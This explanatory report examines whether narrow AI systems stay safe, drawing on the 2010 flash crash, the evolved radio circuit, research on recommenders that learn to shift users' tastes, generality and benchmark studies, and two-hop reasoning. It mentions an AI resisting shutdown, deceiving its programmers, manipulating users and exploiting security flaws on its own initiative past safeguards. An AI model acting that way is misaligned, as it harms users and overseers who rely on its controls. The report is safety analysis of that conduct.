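Arbital states the knowledge, linking and choice conditions. It traces most of the worrying strategies, such as resisting shutdown and deceiving programmers, to some degree of consequentialism combined with some grasp of the relevant domains. Strategic awareness is a special case of the knowledge condition, in which the domain includes the system itself. Arbital's phrase "effectively searchable range" is close to the access condition, but a system may be able to consider an action that it cannot perform. Carlsmith requires a system to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives,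 which implies both a lasting goal and access to actions but doesn't state them separately. Treating those two as separate conditions is this report's reconstruction, as is the list as a whole.

None of the five conditions is sufficient for harm on its own. An encyclopaedia covers sleep, telephones and Go but doesn't act on that information. A detective novelist can link poisons, railway timetables and inheritance law in one plot without intending to kill anyone. A chess program chooses its moves by their consequences, but it considers only consequences on the board. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees for years, and an automatic dialler can ring any bedroom at three in the morning, but neither has a goal that disturbing a Go player would serve. Even a system that meets all five conditions may do no harm if its preferences weigh strongly enough against harmful plans.

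People can also supply a condition that a system lacks. Some researchers have proposed building "oracles", which only answer questions. But as Arbital points out, many proposals for using oracles involve asking them for plans that humans then carry out, so the system can affect the world through its users. Similarly, a user who repeats the same request every morning can maintain a goal for a system that keeps no memory from one day to the next.

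## What harm could narrow systems do all the same?

A narrow system cannot plan in domains it cannot represent, but its actions can still affect them. A thermostat represents only temperature, yet it can run up a heating bill that its owner can't pay. Almost every system in use has such cross-domain effects, meaning consequences outside what it represents. To reason across domains, a system would have to forecast those consequences and choose actions because of them, which a narrow system cannot do.

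### Harm inside the domain

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was a sudden fall in US share prices that largely reversed within the hour. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and shares, gave the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash* and then examine the trading records.

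At 2:32 in the afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to offset possible losses on shares it owned. It used a program with a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

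Volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, absorbed some of the contracts at first and later passed them back and forth among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official figures for a 14-second period in which these traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fund's rule could not distinguish this trading from real demand, so 27,000 contracts traded in one minute would call for 2,430 more sales in the next.

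In about 13 minutes the program sold some 35,000 contracts, and outstanding orders to buy fell to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. At 2:45 an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The E-mini's price then steadied and had nearly recovered by 3:08, although some individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

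CME Group (2010), which ran the futures exchange, replied that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume. Kirilenko and colleagues more usefully compare the sale with the positions of traders who normally buy from one party and sell to the next. Those traders' combined net position never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so the fund was trying to sell far more than they were willing to carry.

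The high-frequency traders' holdings also responded to prices during the crash much as they had on the three previous days. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. The crash did not require any program to malfunction. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* quotes the regulators' conclusion that interaction between such programs "can quickly erode liquidity", the ease of finding someone to trade with. Narrowness still helped limit the damage, since a program that only follows volume cannot find a way around a five-second pause.

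A narrow system can also contribute to harm when someone asks it to. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), researchers found that software for designing medicines could also propose thousands of highly toxic molecules. Nobody made the molecules, and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, notes that their toxicity was only predicted. Medicines and poisons belong to the same domain, molecules and their effects on the body, and the label "drug design" describes the part of that domain that interests the designers.

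Many biological design tools raise the same concern. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises an assessment that rated 13 of 57 leading tools "Red" (high concern) and another 15 "Amber" (needing individual follow-up). Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, warns that the models that advance medical research could also help someone develop new pathogens or get around existing countermeasures. These ratings reflect what a tool might contribute to misuse, not harm that has already occurred. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which describes a report from the US National Academies, gives some reason to treat the ratings with caution, because current models have only a limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease.

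Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* describes viruses that infect bacteria, which researchers designed with AI and built in the laboratory, where some of them worked. The article stresses that a digital design is still several steps away from a real threat. The developers of Evo 2, one of the models involved, had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, and the model did poorly when they tested it on proteins from such viruses. Developers can therefore restrict a narrow system further by leaving out training data. But limiting a system to biology does not protect against misuse, because the user supplies the goal and the rest of the plan.

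### A channel that nobody modelled

Designers don't always know which parts of the world a system can use. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* describes an experiment from around 2000 in which Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. A computer connected ten transistors in different ways through programmable switches, measured each circuit's output, and bred new circuits from those that scored highest. The aim was a signal of 25,000 cycles per second, without the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the timing.

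Oscillation requires such precise conditions that random circuits almost never produce it. When Layzell rewarded only the frequency and strength of oscillation, evolution had nothing to start from. He therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise. For frequencies above 60 cycles per second, the score was

*a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|),

where *a* is the average strength of the output and *f* its average frequency over 20 samples, *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest frequencies among those samples, and *k* is a constant. The fraction rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is largest when the frequency is exactly on target. Nothing in the formula depends on where the signal comes from.

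Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed they did not oscillate stably. They seem to have amplified radio waves from computers in the laboratory, and these waves stayed steady enough during the two milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high resistance that a receiver needs. The output voltage of many of these circuits rose when someone held a hand nearby.

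Some of the circuits happened to pick up a little of the radio signal, which raised their scores, so the computer bred more circuits from them. Their descendants varied, and those that received the signal better scored higher. No step in this process required a forecast, and neither the circuits nor the breeding program represented radio waves, computers or aerials. This is pseudoconsequentialism, since the aerial looks like something an engineer chose for its effect.

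Other circuits came to depend on equipment in the room. Some used the oscilloscope that measured them as part of their wiring and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite extensive filtering of the power supply. None of these circuits hurt anyone, but a safety device with a similar hidden dependence could pass every test in the laboratory and fail elsewhere.

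Bird and Layzell argue that such a sensor can arise only in a physical device whose parts have no fixed role and respond to many kinds of stimulus. In a simulation, the programmer must specify in advance which stimuli can affect the system. If the programmer leaves out radio, no simulated circuit can receive it. AlphaGo was protected in this way, as well as by its lack of knowledge, because its training scores came from simulated games that consisted only of legal moves.

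Arbital's imagined program that uses its memory to imitate a phone signal also turns ordinary hardware into a radio, but it does so by planning. A planner can evaluate a long chain of actions before it takes the first one. Evolution that doesn't forecast later rewards usually needs each step to improve the score, which is why Layzell had to reward noise before he could get an oscillator. It can find a strange shortcut that raises the score immediately, but it is unlikely to build a transmitter, contact a phone network and rent computing power if the reward comes only at the end.

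### Feedback that runs through people

A recommender is a program that chooses what people see, such as the articles on a news site. Suppose its designers score it by how accurately it predicts what users will click. It can improve by learning their tastes, but its score will also rise if their tastes become easier to predict. For example, inflammatory articles might drive moderate readers away and leave a more uniform audience.

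Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study this second route in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that a system's behaviour causes in its own inputs. The change may be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and prevents the collisions it predicts. It is a problem when designers want accurate predictions about people as they are, but the system becomes more accurate by changing those people.

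A system won't necessarily exploit such an opportunity. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the learning method would not lead the system to act on it even with unlimited training. To test whether a method hides an incentive, they built very simple tasks with an intended way to do well and an unintended one.

In one task, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each of which averages zero. Its error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, so zero is the best prediction for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. If a number averages zero and has variance *v* (the average of its squared values), a prediction *p* has an expected error of

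*v* + *p*².

Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current error but removes the variance of the first number from the next round's error. If that variance is 1, the total error falls by about 0.75. An ordinary learning method, which adjusts each prediction to reduce its current error, almost never learned to do this.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often used the trick, even though error was measured as before. A learner that happened to predict above 0.5 had easier numbers to predict later, so the method tended to copy it. As with the evolved radio, selection could favour this effect without any learner having to foresee it.

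The second task is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem about cooperation, in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should never cooperate. Agents trained with the basic method behaved this way, but those trained with population-based training often cooperated. Agents trained with Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, also cooperated in three of five runs, even without a population. Setting a system to maximise only its immediate reward therefore does not reliably stop it from acting as if it were investing in the future.

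Their toy recommender more closely resembles a system with real users. Whenever it shows a type of user an article at the top of the page, users of that type become more interested in similar articles. Users who like what they see return more often, while others gradually leave. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and the audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Only the more accurate recommenders exploited their influence on users; below 60% accuracy, population-based training caused less change than the ordinary method.

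The researchers built this influence into the simulation, so their results cannot show how strongly real recommenders change people. The results do show that changing the training method can make a system exploit its influence, even if its designers keep the same goal. To measure the effect on a real platform, researchers would need to track users' interests over time and separate the recommender's influence from other causes of change.

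Krueger and colleagues also tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that made the future easier in one copy would mostly help the next learner there. This worked well in the two simple tasks but not in the toy recommender.

### The task's label and the feedback

Designers called Layzell's circuit an oscillator and would call a recommender a predictor of clicks, but these labels do not limit what either system can learn to exploit. Training can favour any effect that raises the score used to select among versions of the system, even one that works through a computer across the room or a reader's tastes.

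A system can also do harm when its data measure something other than what their label suggests. Krueger and colleagues mention a model that predicted a lower risk of pneumonia complications for patients with asthma. Those patients had done well because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that treated them less aggressively because of the prediction would endanger them, even though the model had only learned a pattern in its records.

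All these cases are consistent with the premise that a narrow system does not choose actions for the sake of effects it cannot represent. The fund's program did not sell in order to move share prices, and the circuits did not seek out radio waves. But the premise covers only planned action, so it does not rule out harm from accidents, misuse or training that rewards the wrong effect.

Designers can use feedback to restore some protection. A training method that hides the incentive to manipulate users can remove the reason to learn any form of manipulation, including forms that a list of forbidden behaviour would miss. Krueger and colleagues see this as a main advantage of their approach, but warn that the protection is brittle if developers don't know it is there. Someone who changes the training method to improve accuracy could remove the protection without noticing.

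## Does competence in one domain bring competence in others?

Developers could try to keep an AI system narrow, and therefore safer, by giving it only the skills its job requires. A system for designing bridges, for example, would learn engineering but nothing about persuasion, so it could not plan to talk an inspector into approving a bad bridge. The drawbacks of this precaution depend on how closely the skills are related. If engineering and persuasion have little in common, developers lose nothing by leaving persuasion out. If a system good at engineering could easily learn persuasion, developers would have to work to prevent that, and the system's engineering might suffer.

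### Blue cars, red cars and tic-tac-toe

Arbital introduces the question with a deliberately naive proposal to build an AI that has the skills to do good things but not bad ones, so that it couldn't hurt anyone if something went wrong. It compares this to asking for an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. A program that reliably drives any blue car must cope with whatever road it meets, and driving a red car presents the same problems. Developers would have to add a feature specifically to keep the program from driving red cars, and if that feature failed, the program would drive them perfectly well.

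Programs play Go better than any human without being general, although some people had seriously predicted that this was impossible. Arbital therefore rejects the opposite extreme, the belief that even tic-tac-toe requires an algorithm general enough to do anything a person can. If that belief were true, nobody could safely build a tic-tac-toe program without first solving the whole problem of AI safety.

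Some simple arithmetic shows what separates the two extremes. Suppose that learning any one of a group of skills takes *S* units of work on problems that all the skills share, and *c* units on problems peculiar to that skill. A specialist in one skill costs *S* + *c*, so *n* specialists cost *n*(*S* + *c*). A single system that learns all *n* skills does the shared work only once and costs

*S* + *nc*.

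Suppose each skill requires *S* units of learning that all the skills share and *c* units specific to that skill. If *S* is 90 and *c* is 10, ten specialists need 1,000 units in total, while one generalist with all ten skills needs 190. If *S* is 10 and *c* is 90, the specialists still need 1,000, but the generalist needs 910. For safety, *c* matters most, because a system that already has one skill needs only *c* more units to gain the next. With blue and red cars, *c* is close to zero. With tic-tac-toe and recognising pictures of cats, *S* is close to zero, so a system that has learned one has made almost no progress towards the other.

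Few people hold either extreme view, and Arbital lists several positions in between. Some people think making good predictions takes far fewer abilities than acting in the world, so developers could not easily turn a predictor into an agent. Others say the same of a system that only writes plans for humans to carry out, or of one designed to assist people rather than replace them. Another possibility is a system that is superhuman at engineering but poor at human psychology.

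The engineer lacks knowledge of psychology, whereas the predictor and the planner lack the means or the inclination to act. Arbital concedes only that such an engineer might exist at a given moment. If the engineer is a general system, it can still learn psychology, so its ignorance protects people only until it does.

Arbital also argues that people tend to underestimate what different skills share. Sailing a ship and forging an anvil, for example, both require a person to control movements and correct errors in real time. Someone who knows about the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, can see this, but an ancient Greek would have thought the two skills had little in common. Since we still don't know how general intelligence works, Arbital expects further discoveries to reveal more shared problems, and concludes that we should already assume there are more than we can see.

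That conclusion follows only if future discoveries continue the same trend, and AI's history also includes surprises in the other direction. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a LessWrong post from 2014, points out that programs without general intelligence had won at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and that cars could navigate cluttered roads but do little else. The post treats this as a reason to think general intelligence is harder to achieve than researchers had assumed since 1956. General-purpose language models have since weakened that inference, but the examples still show that a skill can seem to need broad understanding when it doesn't.

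### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes in detail how AI could become very capable without any single general agent. He treats AI systems as providers of services, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part. One service would be developing new services. Together, these services could eventually cover every task people want done, a prospect he calls comprehensive AI services. General intelligence would then belong to the whole development process, and an agent would be only one kind of product.

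His argument depends on separating learning from competence. A person learns and acts with the same brain, but AI developers can pool the experience of many copies of a system, train an improved version and release it without the ability to learn further. Even a perfectly general learning method would not give a system every competence, because time, data and computing power are limited. A company that uses powerful learning methods to build a translator therefore has no reason to include them in the translator.

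Translation also shows why Drexler does not rely on ignorance for safety. A translation system works better if it knows some chemistry, history and psychology, since it will meet texts about all of them. But each job is to turn one text into another, and it ends when the translation is finished. If developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, they push it to spend its computation only on translating. Drexler concludes that even superhuman knowledge of the world need not lead to strategic behaviour. Such a system would have wide knowledge, the first of the five conditions for losing the protection of narrowness, but it would not choose actions for their effects on the world or hold a goal after the job was done.

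The argument about bounded tasks is still persuasive when one large model does the translating. The model may be able to do many other things, but a request for a translation gives it no obvious reason to do them. Drexler's picture of separate, specialised products has proved less accurate. Language models trained on loosely selected web text overtook specialised systems at many language tasks, and developers now sell the same model as a translator, a programmer and an adviser. The user's request often sets the boundary between these services, and that boundary is easier to cross than one between two programs.

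Separate services can also form a larger system with abilities that none of them has alone. Suppose one service finds telephone numbers, another places calls and a third predicts how well tired people play Go. None of them could plan to wake Lee Sedol so that he plays worse, but a program that coordinates all three might. Drexler argues that a system of services is not equivalent to a single agent pursuing one goal, but he accepts that people will want systems that plan and act in the world, that services could help someone build dangerous agents, and that researchers need to study how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging.

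### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) accepts that general-purpose AI already exists and asks which combination of properties makes it dangerous. He names autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). AlphaGo was highly intelligent within Go but had almost no generality. A chatbot that waits for each question has generality but little autonomy. Aguirre reserves the term "full" artificial general intelligence for systems that have all three properties at or above the level of top human experts, and he wants governments to prevent their development.

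He recommends replacing them with "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it does not combine all three properties at a high level and people's control over it matches its capability. He would make developers who combine the three properties strictly liable for harm, meaning liable even if they were not careless, and protect the makers of more limited systems from that liability. His proposal is more permissive than a ban on cross-domain knowledge, since a scientific assistant could know about chemistry, law and people if it did not act on its own.

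However, the three properties may not be equally easy to keep apart. Generality and intelligence come from long and expensive training, but a customer may be able to add some autonomy in an afternoon by turning a model into an agent. That alone does not make the model good at long tasks, and Aguirre noted in March 2025 that autonomy still lagged behind the other properties, though major companies were concentrating on it. The absence of a property offers little lasting protection if developers have strong commercial reasons to add it. Aguirre also proposes hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI systems, which would not depend on keeping the properties separate.

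### Is human generality an illusion?

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to the idea of general intelligence itself. They argue that people believe their own intelligence is general because they cannot see their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but ordinary computers play far better, so he is good only by human standards. Evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed, such as moving about and understanding what they see, and many other tasks remain beyond them.

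Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argues that a human brain could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues also base their case for specialisation on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem. A system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as it takes on more of them. Training on several tasks at once can also make a system worse at some of them, an effect known as negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers concentrated on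 that task. They doubt that one system could both predict protein shapes and fold laundry as well as two specialised systems could.

In the earlier calculation, this means that *S* is small, or that sharing has drawbacks of its own. That may well be true of tasks drawn from all possible problems, but the domains that matter for safety belong to the same world and have much in common. Someone who learns to predict people in a negotiation learns something about how they will behave in a game. A cross-domain plan also doesn't require the best possible performance at every step. For example, ruining an opponent's sleep with a telephone call takes little skill, so a generalist could do it even if a specialist would do it far better.

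The system Goldfeder and colleagues want developers to build would not be narrow in the relevant sense either. They define "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the capacity to adapt so as to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns something new. Such a system could learn about telephones and sleep, whether or not anyone called it general. If developers used it only to produce separate specialists, as Drexler recommends, each specialist might still be narrow, but the system that produced them would not be.

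The 2014 LessWrong post uses a small model in which specialists are more powerful than generalists. Each system is scored from 0 to 100 for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its power is the product of the three scores. Three systems, assumed to be equally hard to build, score (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5), so their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500. The most lopsided system is the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores penalises weaknesses. In the post's example, combining the social specialist with a spatial one produces only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, because the two are assumed not to work well together.

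The post's author invented these numbers to show a possibility. One commenter asked why, if specialists have the advantage, humans learned chemical engineering and programming before evolution produced any animal specialised in them. The author doubted that evolution was a good guide. But the model does show a danger that a simple contrast between narrow and general systems can miss, which is that a system might have just enough general ability to link domains and an overwhelming advantage in one of them, such as manipulating people.

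### What correlated test scores can show

If skills rely on much of the same underlying processing, systems that are good at one should often be good at others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern in people. Pupils' marks in French and English correlated at 0.67, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A single score based on all their tests correlated even more strongly with French, at 0.88. He proposed that one general factor, now called *g*, partly explained performance on every test.

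Researchers have since looked for a similar factor in language models. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, analyses scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Epoch AI used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated the missing scores from those of similar models. It then applied principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component captured about half of the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight in this component, whether it tested science, mathematics, programming or games, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on the rest.

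A separate Epoch AI analysis compared how pairs of benchmarks ranked the models tested on both. The median correlation between the rankings was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is thus almost as good a guide to its rank in another subject as to its rank on a second mathematics test.

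The correlations do not show that developers cannot produce a model that is good at mathematics but bad at programming. Suppose that mathematics and computer security share nothing, and that a developer releases a model every year. The developer devotes 10 units of training to each skill in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third. The two skills will be perfectly correlated across the three models. Yet the developer could have devoted 40 units to mathematics and none to security in the third year, and that model would have been just as good at mathematics.

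The strength of a correlation also depends on which models the researchers compare. Suppose that each score is the sum of a part *A*, which both scores share, and a part that is independent for each score and has variance *v*. The correlation between the scores is

Var(*A*) / (Var(*A*) + *v*).

Let *v* be 1. If the models span many years and *A* has a variance of 4, the correlation is 0.8. If they all come from the same few months and *A* has a variance of 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.2, even though no model has changed. *A* could also be the money or computing power that went into the models, rather than an ability inside them.

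This is a practical problem for the benchmark data because, as Epoch AI says, models separated by years differ on almost any task. One measure in its data covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any two tests would rank those two models in the same order. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common, which makes the individual correlations uncertain.

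Arbital compares *g* to a hypothetical "Fly-Q" that predicts both how fast a pigeon flies and how tightly it turns. Such a score would not explain how birds stay in the air. Similarly, *g* describes differences among people, whereas the argument about general intelligence concerns what lets humans learn so many domains that chimpanzees cannot. Arbital accepts *g* as some evidence for general intelligence but gives much more weight to the comparison between species.

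Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis gives slight support to the contingent world. Models score highly on it if they are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, which is why the analysis has "Claudiness" in its title. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on models that act as agents, and this had apparently not made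 its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline statistically significant. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training material is also some evidence for the contingent world, though they might buy such material even if what a model learned from it carried over well to other tasks.

Testing a model on an ability that no developer had trained for, such as learning an unfamiliar environment, could help distinguish the two worlds. But outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training. Even in the contingent world, models might not stay narrow. Developers could in principle leave out a dangerous skill, but they would keep adding skills as long as customers paid for them.

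The choice of tests also affects the result. The *ADELE technical blog* reports that Ilić (2023) found a single general factor in language models, while Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog attributes the conflict partly to tests that cover too few kinds of ability. Psychologists took decades to assemble a broad enough range of tests for people, and AI may need a different range.

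### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that a single scale could describe intelligence. Like Legg and Hutter, they understand general intelligence as success at many goals in many environments. But they see no correct way to weight the possible goals and environments, so two equally reasonable scales could rank the same systems differently. In their view, general intelligence varies by degree along many dimensions.

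On one view, human intelligence is "familiar" and AI is likely to be "strange", combining superhuman abilities with surprising failures. An image-recognition program might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do, and still recognise most objects reliably. On this view, a system should therefore not be judged by one kind of task. A ridiculous error does not show that it lacks ability elsewhere, and a high IQ score does not show that it has the wider abilities such a score may indicate in a person.

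This makes uneven ability less reassuring, though it can still block some plans. If a plan has four steps and a system has a 0.9 probability of succeeding at each, independently of the others, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the system's probability of success at one step is only 0.1, the total drops to about 0.07. A system that is bad at psychology would therefore struggle with any plan that depends on deceiving people. But it might find another plan that avoids the weak step, or ask a person to do that part. The weakness offers protection only while every workable plan requires the system to do something it does badly.

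### Training in mathematics

Researchers can test whether one skill brings another by training a model in one domain and measuring the effect on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics. They first examined more than 20 openly available reasoning models. For most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other domains.

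Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers also trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems alone. One copy was trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. The researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers. Another copy was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Huan and colleagues report.

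| Test | Before training | After imitating solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

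The two trained copies ended up only 4 points apart in mathematics, but almost 19 points apart in programming and almost 28 in following instructions. Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every score in the table, while imitation made the model worse at four of the tasks. A model's competence in mathematics therefore doesn't determine its competence elsewhere, which depends heavily on how it learned mathematics.

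Huan and colleagues summarise the effect with a transferability index. For each group of tests, they average the gains as fractions of the original scores, divide by the same average for mathematics, and multiply by 100. For tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, the index was +29.3 after reinforcement learning and −41.2 after imitation. For other reasoning tasks it was positive for both copies, but that result depends heavily on the planning test, where a low original score makes the relative gain very large. Part of that gain may also have come from learning the test's answer format, since both methods raised the score by more than 50 points.

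The researchers also found that, on mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mainly affected the model's use of connecting words such as "But" and "So", while imitation changed many kinds of words, including irrelevant ones. Reinforcement learning also shifted the model's internal representations less than imitation did. These results fit the idea that reinforcement learning had taught the model a way of working through problems that is useful in several subjects, which is the kind of shared work Arbital describes.

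The model had already read a large amount of text about programming, science and medicine before it was trained on mathematics. Practice in mathematics may have helped it use that knowledge better. The experiment does not show that mathematics could teach programming to a system that knew nothing about it. But because language models start with some knowledge of almost every domain, a general improvement in reasoning can make many skills usable at once, including skills that nobody meant to improve.

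### Security skill from training in coding

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as the company's most capable model to date. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. According to the trade publication ITPro, many of the previously unknown flaws the model found in testing were critical, and some had gone unnoticed for nearly three decades. Anthropic limited access to a group of organisations that included Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix their software before such a model became widely available.

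According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and its skill at them arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. To find a security flaw, a programmer reads the code, works out what it will do with an input that its author did not expect, and tests the guess. Someone repairing an ordinary bug does much the same. Coding and hacking are closely related because repairing a flaw and exploiting it require most of the same knowledge.

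This is the clearest case in this section of a model gaining a dangerous skill along with a useful one, but the evidence has limits. It rests on a company's account of its own model, without specifying how much each kind of training contributed. Even without special training in security, the model could have learned about it from the extensive public discussion of the subject. The two skills are also closely related, so the case gives little reason to expect that training in coding would make a model good at, say, designing biological viruses or manipulating people.

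Anthropic tried to separate cybersecurity skill from other abilities in its next release, Claude Opus 4.7. ITPro quotes the company as saying that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity abilities. Other abilities improved over the previous version, Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports that the score on a document reasoning test rose from 57.1% to 80.6% and that biomolecular reasoning also improved significantly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the new model's cybersecurity skill to be similar to that of Opus 4.6.

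One skill seems to have stayed roughly level while others rose, which would be surprising if a single ability governed everything. It is less clear whether Anthropic's efforts to reduce that skill were the cause, since Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview in general and the company presented the reduction as an experiment. Anthropic also added safeguards that detect and block requests suggesting prohibited or high-risk uses. Like the feature that keeps a program from driving red cars, these safeguards are an added part that can fail and leave the underlying skill intact. They also respond to what users ask for, so they might not catch a model that exploited a security flaw on its own initiative while carrying out a harmless request.

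## Can language models link knowledge from different domains?

Large language models are trained on text about telephones, sleep and Go, so they have the information AlphaGo lacked. They clearly meet the first condition for losing the protection of narrowness, which is knowledge of several domains. It is harder to tell whether they meet the second, which is linking that knowledge. A model could store the facts that late calls wake people and that tired people play badly without inferring that a late call could make an opponent play worse. Researchers can test whether a model makes this inference without asking whether it would try to make the call.

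### Joining two facts

A common test is the two-hop question, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" To answer it, a model needs two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that he married Yoko Ono, which it may have learned from unrelated documents. Researchers call Lennon the bridge because he connects the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer.

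To name John Lennon's wife when a question refers to him without naming him, a language model has to identify Lennon and then recall whom he married. A model that reasons in writing can output "John Lennon" first. The name becomes part of the text it reads, so only the second step remains. A model that must answer immediately has to do both steps internally, which its design makes difficult. A standard language model passes information through a stack of layers once for each token of output, so it has to identify Lennon in the lower layers and look up his wife in the layers that remain. If the marriage is stored only in a layer below the one where the model identifies Lennon, the information has already passed the layer it needs. Writing the name down lets the model process it from the bottom of the stack, with every layer available again.

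Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with invented facts, so that no model could have memorised the answers. They made up 693 sets of a person, a spouse and the spouse's birthplace. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models (Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on the separate facts, each in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the sets, the training also included the two-hop question, which asks where the person's spouse was born, and its answer, to give the models practice at joining facts. They then asked the models the two-hop questions for the other 243 sets.

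The models recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they didn't. An unlucky storage order could not explain this failure. Random storage would put about half of the pairs in a usable order, so accuracy should have been near 50%. The researchers also forced Llama to store the facts in the right order, and separately trained it to represent the link between them internally, but neither change helped.

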